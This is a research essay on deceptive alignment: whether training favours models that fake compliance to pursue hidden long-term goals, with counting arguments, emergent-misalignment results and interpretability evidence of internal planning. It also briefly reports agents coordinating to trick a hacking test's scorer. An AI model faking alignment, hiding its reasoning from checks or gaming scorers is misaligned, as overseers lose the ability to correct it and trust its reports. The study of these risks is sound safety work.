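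## Which goals are cheap to specify once a world model exists?

In the worked example, the goal took only 50 bits to specify, compared with 10,000 for the search procedure and 1,000,000 for the world model. If pretraining supplies the world model, and perhaps a planner too, the goal becomes a much larger share of what remains to be specified. The goal also largely determines whether the system is dangerous.

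Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure that works out how to achieve things in that world, and a mesa-objective for the procedure to achieve:

$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{procedure}) + K(\text{objective}).$$

Hubinger doesn't expect real networks to divide this neatly, but he thinks conclusions from the simplified picture will carry over. On hard and varied tasks, every successful model has to understand the world and make plans, whatever its goal. He therefore treats the world model and the procedure as equally long in all of them, so only the objective makes a difference.

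### Three ways to do well in training

Hubinger assumes very thorough training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the screen, and it learned to go right instead. Moving the coin during training fixes this, and Hubinger imagines developers adding such cases until only a model that fully understands the training goal can succeed. He describes three kinds of model that would still remain and would behave identically in training.

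An internally aligned model has the training goal itself as its objective, spelled out in its weights.

A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer, a short reference to the place in its world model where it represents what the developers want. Hubinger compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This rule usually leads the duckling to follow its mother, but it fails if the duckling sees a person first.

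A deceptively aligned model has a long-term goal other than the one it is being trained to pursue. It understands that training will change it if it performs badly, so it complies to be able to pursue its own goal later.

The internally aligned model has to store the whole training goal, and the corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer precise enough to be right in every training case. The deceptively aligned model only has to store the simplest goal that extends far enough into the future to make compliance worthwhile. Suppose these take 20,000, 300 and 50 bits. If the developers make the training goal more complicated, the first two figures may rise, but the third stays at 50. Hubinger concludes that deception eventually becomes the shortest option.

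The deceptive model instead takes longer to run, because it has to work out repeatedly that compliance serves its goal. Hubinger considers speed its only disadvantage, but he doubts that this will prevent deception. In translation experiments, networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new data, so he expects developers to keep giving models more computation than they need.

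### Why prediction may be an exception

This argument applies only if the training goal is complex. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues argue that prediction is a simple goal. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world behind it. Once a model can do that, the only thing left to specify is little more than "minimize prediction error", which they consider about as short as the simplest long-term goals. A model with the predictive goal its developers intended therefore needn't take longer to specify than one with a simple long-term goal.

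They think the goal "satisfy human preferences" is different, because even a perfect world model leaves open which facts about people count as their preferences. RL from human feedback replaces prediction with a goal of this kind. RL also gives a model more reason to learn about its own situation, including that it is in training. It couldn't deceive in this way without that knowledge.

In the discussion of his 2022 talk, Hubinger put the chance of deceptively aligned models at about 80% if transformative AI first came from RL in complex environments, and at about 30% if it first came from language modelling. He asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. Current systems combine both kinds of training, so neither figure applies directly.

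Prediction may be a less clear exception than it looks, because a predictor also needs some representation of where its data come from, which Hubinger and colleagues call its "camera", and specifying the right one could take further bits. Carlsmith also doesn't see why prediction error should be much simpler than the reward in the current episode. If a pointer to reward is just as short, RL also has an objective that is easy to specify and involves no hidden long-term goal, although a model that pursued reward for its own sake might be unsafe in other ways.

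### How long is a pointer?

Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a model could save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A deceptive model saves less than this, because it still has to represent honesty to imitate it. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal.

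A more complex concept may not take more parameters to specify as a goal. Carlsmith's example is a model that understands both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent things. It isn't clear why making *wabi-sabi* the goal would take more parameters than making pleasure the goal. It might if the model kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, but the difference would be small. In his illustration, the training goal is at position 12,634 and some suitable long-term goals are among the first 100. Writing down 12,634 takes 14 bits, and writing down 100 takes 7.

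For a more general estimate, Carlsmith supposes that the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, or about a quadrillion. Each concept can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average. If the pointer to the training goal is about average length, even the simplest alternative goal can save at most 50 bits. If each bit takes one parameter, that saving is one part in 20 billion of the model's parameters. Carlsmith concludes that deceptive models probably do have simpler goals, but that the difference may be tiny.

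The estimate assumes that the training goal corresponds to a single concept. A goal with many conditions and exceptions might need pointers to 40 concepts (2,000 bits), plus instructions for combining them. Hubinger's argument is strongest for goals like this. But a language model may already have a single concept of "a good assistant" that covers most of the exceptions.

### When 50 bits matter

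A difference in simplicity that is tiny compared with the whole model can still decide which model training finds. On Carlsmith's preferred account of simplicity bias, simplicity helps by freeing parameters for other work, so saving 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matters. But he understands Hubinger to assume that the probability of training picking a model depends on its simplicity. If each additional bit halves that probability, a model that is 50 bits simpler is $2^{50}$ times as likely to be picked, however many parameters the two models share.

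Fifty bits should also be compared with the size of the fine-tuning update rather than with a trillion parameters, because the base model is already given. In the worked example, the search policy that reused existing planning machinery needed 550 additional bits, and the smallest update that Morris and colleagues trained contained 208 bits. Fifty bits is a substantial share of either, about 9% of the first and 24% of the second.

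A better reason to discount the 50 bits is that nobody knows the other terms in the sum that precisely. Hubinger's comparison depends on the world models and procedures cancelling out, and Carlsmith doubts that they do in messy networks. If a deceptive model needed 60 more bits to decide when to comply and when to defect, it would be 10 bits longer overall, and the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 against it.

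Hubinger agrees that the size of the gap matters. He describes developers as "some number of bits underwater", meaning that they have to add that much selection pressure to get a model that isn't deceptive. He suggests that ten bits might be manageable by training several models and combining them, while 10,000 might require a fundamentally different kind of training. Fifty bits is closer to the manageable end. But the pressure has to come from something that distinguishes deceptive models from non-deceptive ones, and their behaviour in training doesn't. Hubinger guesses that checking a model's written reasoning would supply only about two bits, because a model can deceive without writing down that it is deceiving.

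If training strongly selected for simple goals, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce models that try to maximize hydrogen, even if every task was about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. Defenders of strong selection for simplicity could reply that concepts important in training are easier to turn into goals, but then the same should be true of the training goal and the reward.

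### Does a deceptive model need the same pointer?

One reader of Hubinger's talk objected that a deceptive model needs a pointer to the training goal. To comply on purpose, it must plan to score well on that goal, so its world model must contain a representation of the goal that its plans can refer to. An aligned model could use the same representation as its objective, while the deceptive model would have to store a further goal as well.

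Hubinger's answer depends on the difference between weights and activations. The deceptive model's weights can contain a world model, a planner and an unrelated goal without specifying what the developers want, because the model can infer what training rewards each time it runs. This inference takes computation but doesn't make the program longer. The corrigibly aligned model's weights must already contain the pointer to what the developers want.

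Hubinger's answer works best if the stored world model is very compact. If it contained little more than the laws of physics, for example, any reference to human wishes would have to be long, and a deceptive model could avoid storing one by deriving those wishes as it ran. But a pretrained language model was trained on enormous amounts of text about instructions, requests and what people find helpful, so it probably stores such concepts explicitly. The free world model therefore weakens Hubinger's answer, because it makes pointers to the training goal short as well.

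He could still reply that it's hard to find the exact concept. "What this person says", "what the head of the company says" and "what the computer records as reward" agree in most training cases but not all. When they differ, a model with a slightly wrong pointer loses reward, whereas a deceptive model can switch to the correct interpretation as soon as it learns it. How much this helps deception depends on how often such cases appear in training. Without them, an inexact pointer gets full reward, and training may well produce a model that has the wrong goal but isn't deceptive.

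### What the model learns first

The comparisons so far are between finished models. But gradient descent may end at whichever one it reaches first, so Hubinger also considers the order in which a model learns things.

Hubinger expects a model to begin with some knowledge of the world and rough proxies for the training goal, such as "go right". Both improve with training, but he expects the knowledge to get ahead, because on hard problems most of the early gains come from understanding the world. The model's knowledge then represents what training rewards more accurately than its proxies do. Gradient descent can close this gap by replacing the proxies with a pointer to that knowledge, or by extending them into long-term goals that give the model a reason to comply with training. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier, because a pointer may need many small corrections, while a long-term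 goal immediately puts all of the model's knowledge about training to use.

In 2023, Wheaton argued that the early knowledge Hubinger worries about favours alignment. On this view, pretraining teaches a language model what the intended goal is before the model pursues any goal. When fine-tuning starts to give the model goals, it already has the right concept, and gradient descent can connect that concept to behaviour directly.

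Hubinger and Wheaton disagree mainly about whether the model already has a wrong goal by the time it understands its training. Hubinger's account starts with an agent that has already learned proxies, which fits RL from random weights. A base model fits Wheaton's account better, because it has learned the concepts but doesn't yet have any proxies for the RL task.

But the base model has learned the concept "make the tests pass" as well as "fix the program", and a coding task may reward both equally. If RL strengthens the wrong one early, the model has a proxy goal after all, and the path to deception that Hubinger describes can start from there. Pretraining also teaches models a great deal about how training works, which a deceptive model would need, although Hubinger distinguishes this from a model's knowledge that it is itself in training.

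Hubinger's account of how models become deceptive also has gaps. The reader who raised the objection about pointers noted that not every proxy has an obvious long-term version. "Start wrapping up this attempt", for example, only makes sense near the end of a task. Hubinger also argues that developers spend much more computation on pretraining than on fine-tuning, and takes this as evidence that models gain knowledge before good proxies. A questioner suggested that the ratio might instead show that goals take little computation to learn. Hubinger replied that this is true only once a model understands the world, but agreed that it's unclear what the ratio implies about timing.

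### Counting goals

Even if no deceptive goal is simpler than the training goal, deceptive goals may be far more numerous. Suppose every pointer to a concept takes 50 bits, and one concept in a thousand could serve as a long-term goal that motivates compliance. Then there are about a trillion deceptive models for every model that points to the training goal. If training picked one of these equally short models at random, it would almost always pick a deceptive one. This is a form of the counting argument, which Carlsmith discusses in his report on "schemers", his term for deceptive models of this kind.

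Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Of the functions that fit a set of training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so similar counting would imply that neural networks nearly always fail on new data. Their example is a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, but networks do learn to add.

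Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but reached a network that was 98.5% accurate on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. It works for the faces of a die, because people design dice to land on each face equally often, but not for all the orientations a die could come to rest in, since dice almost never balance on a corner.

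The parody defeats a simple count of functions, but it is less effective against a count that gives shorter programs more weight. Each sum in the addition example is one of 19,999 numbers, so memorizing 992 of them takes about

$$992 \times \log_2 19{,}999 \approx 14{,}200 \text{ bits}.$$

A program that adds is much shorter than one that memorizes answers, so a strong enough preference for short programs favours addition, however many ways there are to memorize. A deceptive model avoids the penalty on long programs because it can work out the right answers from what it knows. So a preference for simplicity can explain why networks generalize, but it doesn't rule out deception.

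Belrose and Pope report that Carlsmith responded, in comments on a draft, that he puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. Training seems to have many ways to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is some further reason why training would avoid it. He admits that this isn't very principled. Belrose and Pope answer that people could once have made the same argument about overfitting. But memorized answers are longer, which gives a reason why training would avoid overfitting. Nobody has a comparable calculation for deception, so the hazy argument still seems a fair reason not to dismiss the possibility, though we can't use it to estimate how likely deception is.

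A more basic objection is that the model may not have separate parts for holding a goal and pursuing it. The count of a trillion goals assumes the model has a slot that can hold any concept, attached to machinery that will pursue whatever is in it. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to build this, because machinery that can serve any goal has to keep information that the current task doesn't need. They expect training to produce a collection of learned responses to different contexts, which people may later describe as a goal.

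They also doubt that an explicit objective would make a system pursue it coherently. In their example, a language model proposes operation plans for a hospital, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect that, with enough proposals, this planner would find plans that exploit flaws in the classifier and are bad for patients, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room and never operating. They don't expect it to scheme, for instance by blackmailing the hospital's managers, because nothing in the classifier's training would give such a plan an especially good score. The example is less relevant if the planner reuses mechanisms from a model of people, who do pursue goals across many situations.

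### Evidence from emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment gives some evidence about which concepts are easy to reuse in fine-tuning. When Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the training examples fit both "write insecure code but otherwise behave well" and "behave badly". If the model already has a general concept of bad behaviour, the second rule is shorter because it needs no exception.

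Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared broad misalignment with misalignment on one task and argued that the broad kind is easier to induce, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule to look for narrower solutions. They found no strong examples of a model that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, although their schedules may have missed a narrow one.

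They also found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Li and colleagues tested a similar idea on 822 prompts. They used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the training examples, then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 rate how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation and averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, so prediction for a single prompt is probably weaker. Still, what the model had learned before fine-tuning clearly affected how the bad behaviour spread.

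The same experiments are evidence against a single pointer to "bad behaviour". When Li and colleagues kept the content of a dataset but presented it as code instead of advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also looked for the direction in the activations that distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones. In one model, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.28%.

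Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona, because distance and harmfulness were almost uncorrelated on average when they instructed four models to be evil (−0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code). But the models differed widely. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, and for Gemma it was +0.69 with the instruction. The results are evidence against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but fine-tuning could still select a character that appears more readily in some contexts than in others.

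Some of the findings may also depend on accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, mostly because of differences in response length. When the lengths were similar, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

Easy reuse of concepts doesn't imply a mesa-objective. These studies mostly score answers to separate questions, and a model can give a harmful answer out of habit or by imitating a harmful character, without planning toward any result. The studies provide even less evidence about deceptive alignment, since a deceptively aligned model that suspected a test would have a reason to answer all 822 prompts harmlessly.

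## Do language models tuned by reinforcement learning plan internally?

Researchers have to look at how a model chooses its outputs to tell whether it plans toward a goal, because its answers to separate questions can't show this. A network that plans should represent the states its possible actions would lead to and use those states to compare the actions. Its choice should also change when researchers alter those representations.

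Probes alone can't establish that a language model plans internally. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos requires no planning. They instead propose two causal tests for language models. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to that word.

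Suppose a model is given "The capital of Texas" and represents "Austin" before it writes "is". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model has planned forward. It has planned backward only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

A model could pass both tests without considering any alternative to the word it settled on, so passing them doesn't make it a mesa-optimizer.

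It also matters where the planning happens. A language model computes each token in one forward pass through its layers, and a plan could form and take effect within that pass. Later passes can use the activations from earlier tokens, so a plan could also last for several words without appearing in the text. The model can also write its plan in the text.

### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program uses this network to guide a tree search. The researchers ran the network without the search, so it had to choose each move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens, which lets researchers examine each square's activations separately.

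To find positions that simple heuristics couldn't handle, they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. A network that looks ahead should represent the square where the rook will land before it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the original. Doing this in layer 10 for the square of the follow-up move (the rook's square in the example) lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the square of the first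 move, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often passed information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. Blocking this single connection reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified the follow-up move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

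The network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it considers more than one line and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. This behavior varied greatly between positions.

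*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) concludes that learned priors can override a network's look-ahead. It repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to forget, to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked and been overridden.

The network learned chess through supervised training on the results of tree searches by an earlier version, which directly encouraged it to imitate search. It didn't inherit its model of the game from predictive pretraining. Its designers also built some of the rules into the input, which includes, for each square, the other squares a piece could reach from there in one move.

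### Planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban from reward alone. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate model for predicting the effects of its moves. It trained for 250 million steps. Before each move, it ran its three layers three times, each time starting from the results of the last.

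The researchers trained linear probes to decode, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the extra computation made these routes more accurate predictions of its later moves.

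To test whether the agent used the routes, they built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short route. They then added the probes' vectors to its activations, so that it represented the squares on the short route as ones it would never enter and the start of the long route as its next step. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. In 200 other levels, similar edits made it push a box along the longer route in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

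The evidence that the agent compares plans is weaker. In some levels, the probes first showed an obvious route that was blocked and then a longer one that worked, as if the agent had evaluated and rejected the first route. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. They also found that during training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

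RL can evidently produce internal planning without a pretrained world model. This fits the compression argument, because Sokoban's rules have a very short description and its levels vary enormously, so a search policy saves a lot of description length even if it has to learn the rules itself. A pretrained model would add little. The agent's design may also have helped, because the agent feeds its results back into itself, which Ivan Vendrov expected to favour search. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, a standard design without this feedback.

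### Another meaning of "mesa-optimization"

Some work on "mesa-optimization" in transformers is about how they learn from examples in their prompt, not about planning. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues used the term this way in 2023.

Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the network has to predict the number that goes with 4. It could fit the rule $y = wx$ by starting from $w = 0$ and repeating the update

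$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \sum_i (y_i - w x_i)\, x_i.$$

This gives $w = 1.5$, then 2.25, and eventually a value very close to 3. The prediction for 4 rises from 6 to 9 and approaches 12. Von Oswald and colleagues argued that some trained transformers perform steps like these as they process the prompt.

A network that does this is running an optimization process whose objective is to fit the examples. It finds a value of $w$ that fits data it has already seen, and it doesn't have to represent what would happen if it acted. Jenner and colleagues call this kind of learning "algorithmically quite distinct" from look-ahead. Such a network shows that training can put an optimizer inside a transformer, which is part of what Hubinger and colleagues predicted, but it isn't evidence of planning toward a goal in the world.

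### Rhymes in language models

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model used an internal feature for "rabbit" to choose the rhyme and to write a line that suited it. Lindsey and colleagues found that intervening on such features changed both the rhyme and the words before it.

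Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model wrote the next line, "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The edit changed the adjective as well as the rhyme word, so this example passes the test for backward planning.

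Another of their experiments comes closer to a choice between actions. The model read a history of choices between A and B that ended with A, was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and then had to choose again. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these representations reversed the model's choice in both directions. The model clearly used its representation of the strategy, but that strategy depended on an outcome given in the prompt, so the task didn't require predicting the result of either action.

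These experiments show that planned words and strategies can affect what a model writes, but not that the model compares several options by their predicted results. The models had also finished all of their training, so the experiments can't show whether the planning came from pretraining or later tuning.

### Larger models plan more

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

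The researchers found features for the planned word and changed their strength. Switching the features off made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously gotten right. Making the features five times as strong greatly improved performance in cases the models had gotten wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

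The same models did much less planning in poetry. Given the first lines of 985 couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% with a proper rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its rhyme features, it switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it did some forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines written with and without this change, then had the model finish each line while steering it toward the new rhyme. The new rhyme was about equally likely in both cases, which suggests that the model hadn't written the rest of the line to fit the new ending.

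Other 2026 studies also find that planning increases with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the second rhyming word of a couplet. In Gemma-3 models, probes at the line break were more accurate than probes at the start of the second line, and the largest gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) found evidence of planning even in the smallest models it tested, though weaker there. It also showed that adding a simple vector to the activations could change a planned rhyme.

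Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these abilities are piecemeal. A model may learn to plan when writing "an accountant" but not when writing a couplet, and it uses different mechanisms for different tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a base model contains one general planner, learned from predicting people, which RL could redirect. But the largest model they studied is small by current standards, and the Claude models seem to plan further ahead. A larger model could also have many separate planning mechanisms that together cover most of what a general planner would do.

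### Comparing base models with tuned ones

To find out whether RL makes use of a world model learned in pretraining, researchers have to compare a base model with its tuned version. Hanna and Ameisen compared the outputs of base and tuned models. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The researchers attribute this to the training data, because the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, a focus of tuning. The comparison doesn't show whether tuning changed the planning mechanisms, and it doesn't separate the effects of RL from those of other training after pretraining.

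They do suggest a reason why RL might encourage planning, though they haven't tested it. In pretraining, the model always receives the actual text so far, even if it would have written something else. If it gives too low a probability to "an", the next step still supplies "an", and the model can easily predict "accountant". In RL, if the model writes "a" instead, it has to continue from that. A poor choice can spoil what follows and reduce the reward, which puts more pressure on the model to plan.

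Gurnee and colleagues compared the internal representations of a base model and its tuned version. In one example, a user wrote that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that their pain was now gone. While the tuned model was still reading that sentence, the lens showed words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous". At the same point in the base model, the lens showed only "pain", "now" and "feels". In related tests, both models gave similar answers, but the base model tended not to represent its reaction until it began to reply. Tuning apparently led the model to evaluate the situation earlier. An early evaluation would be useful for planning, but it isn't the same as comparing possible replies.

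In another comparison, Gurnee and colleagues separated the effect of RL from that of other training. They gave 40 ordinary programming requests to each saved version of a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents about cheating in programming tasks and then trained by RL on programming. The lens already detected words such as "fake" and "secretly" after the training on documents, and the signal became stronger after RL. Later safety training weakened the signal but didn't remove it.

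In this case, RL amplified a representation that already existed, as the pretraining argument would predict. But that representation came from fine-tuning on documents about cheating, since a comparison model without that training showed almost none of it. A representation of "secretly" also doesn't predict what an action would do. The comparison suggests how RL might reuse a concept, but not whether the tuned model uses an inherited world model to choose between actions.

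### Planning in written reasoning

RL often makes a model write out longer reasoning, which may reduce its need to plan internally. To test how much a model depends on the representations their lens detects, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active ones at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this treatment reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step. On the GSM8K maths problems, the model did much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. They think this is because the written steps replaced results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally.

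This complicates the suggestion that RL encourages internal planning. RL may create pressure to plan, but a model can respond by writing its plan down. The lens also typically finds only about 25 representations active at once, which seems too few for a broad internal search. But the lens doesn't capture most of the network's activity, so a search could still run there.

Goal-directed behavior in deployed systems doesn't settle whether they plan internally. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated for days to trick the scorer of a hacking test. This persistence could come from search inside the network, from plans the agents wrote down and shared, or from imitating persistent hackers.

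### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to find one representation of the world in a base model and track it through RL. Researchers would need an environment whose state they can record exactly, such as a small set of program files that the model changes by issuing commands.

The researchers would first look for activations in the base model that represent what a command will do, such as whether deleting a certain file will make the tests fail. To confirm that the base model uses this representation, they would alter it and check that the model's prediction of the test results changed to match. They would then train the model by RL on tasks in this environment and repeat the alteration at several points during training to see whether it changed which command the model chose.

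For example, the model might have to choose between deleting the file and editing it. If it compares the predicted results, making either option look harmful should push it toward the other. A learned habit of avoiding anything associated with failure could produce the same pattern, so the researchers would also have to change the goal. If the task were to make the tests fail, to check that an alarm works, the same alterations should have the opposite effect.

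The results would distinguish between several explanations:

| Effect on the base model's choice | Effect after RL | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Changes to suit the goal | RL connected the inherited world model to the choice of actions |
| Changes to suit the goal | Changes to suit the goal | The base model could already plan this way, perhaps from predicting people, and RL kept or strengthened the ability |
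| None | None | The tuned model relies on habits, or on a different representation |

In the last case, the researchers would have to look for a representation that developed during RL. If altering it changed the model's choices, the tuned model would be planning with a world model it had learned during RL rather than pretraining.

Gupta and colleagues did part of this when they overwrote the state representations in their Rubik's Cube networks. But those networks had learned from explicit labels, and the edit changed the current state rather than the predicted result of a move. Finding a suitable representation in a language model will be harder, because current models often predict the results of commands badly. If an edit had no effect, the model might not plan, or the researchers might have edited the wrong activations. Confirming the representation in the base model reduces this uncertainty,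 but RL could still move the information elsewhere in the network.
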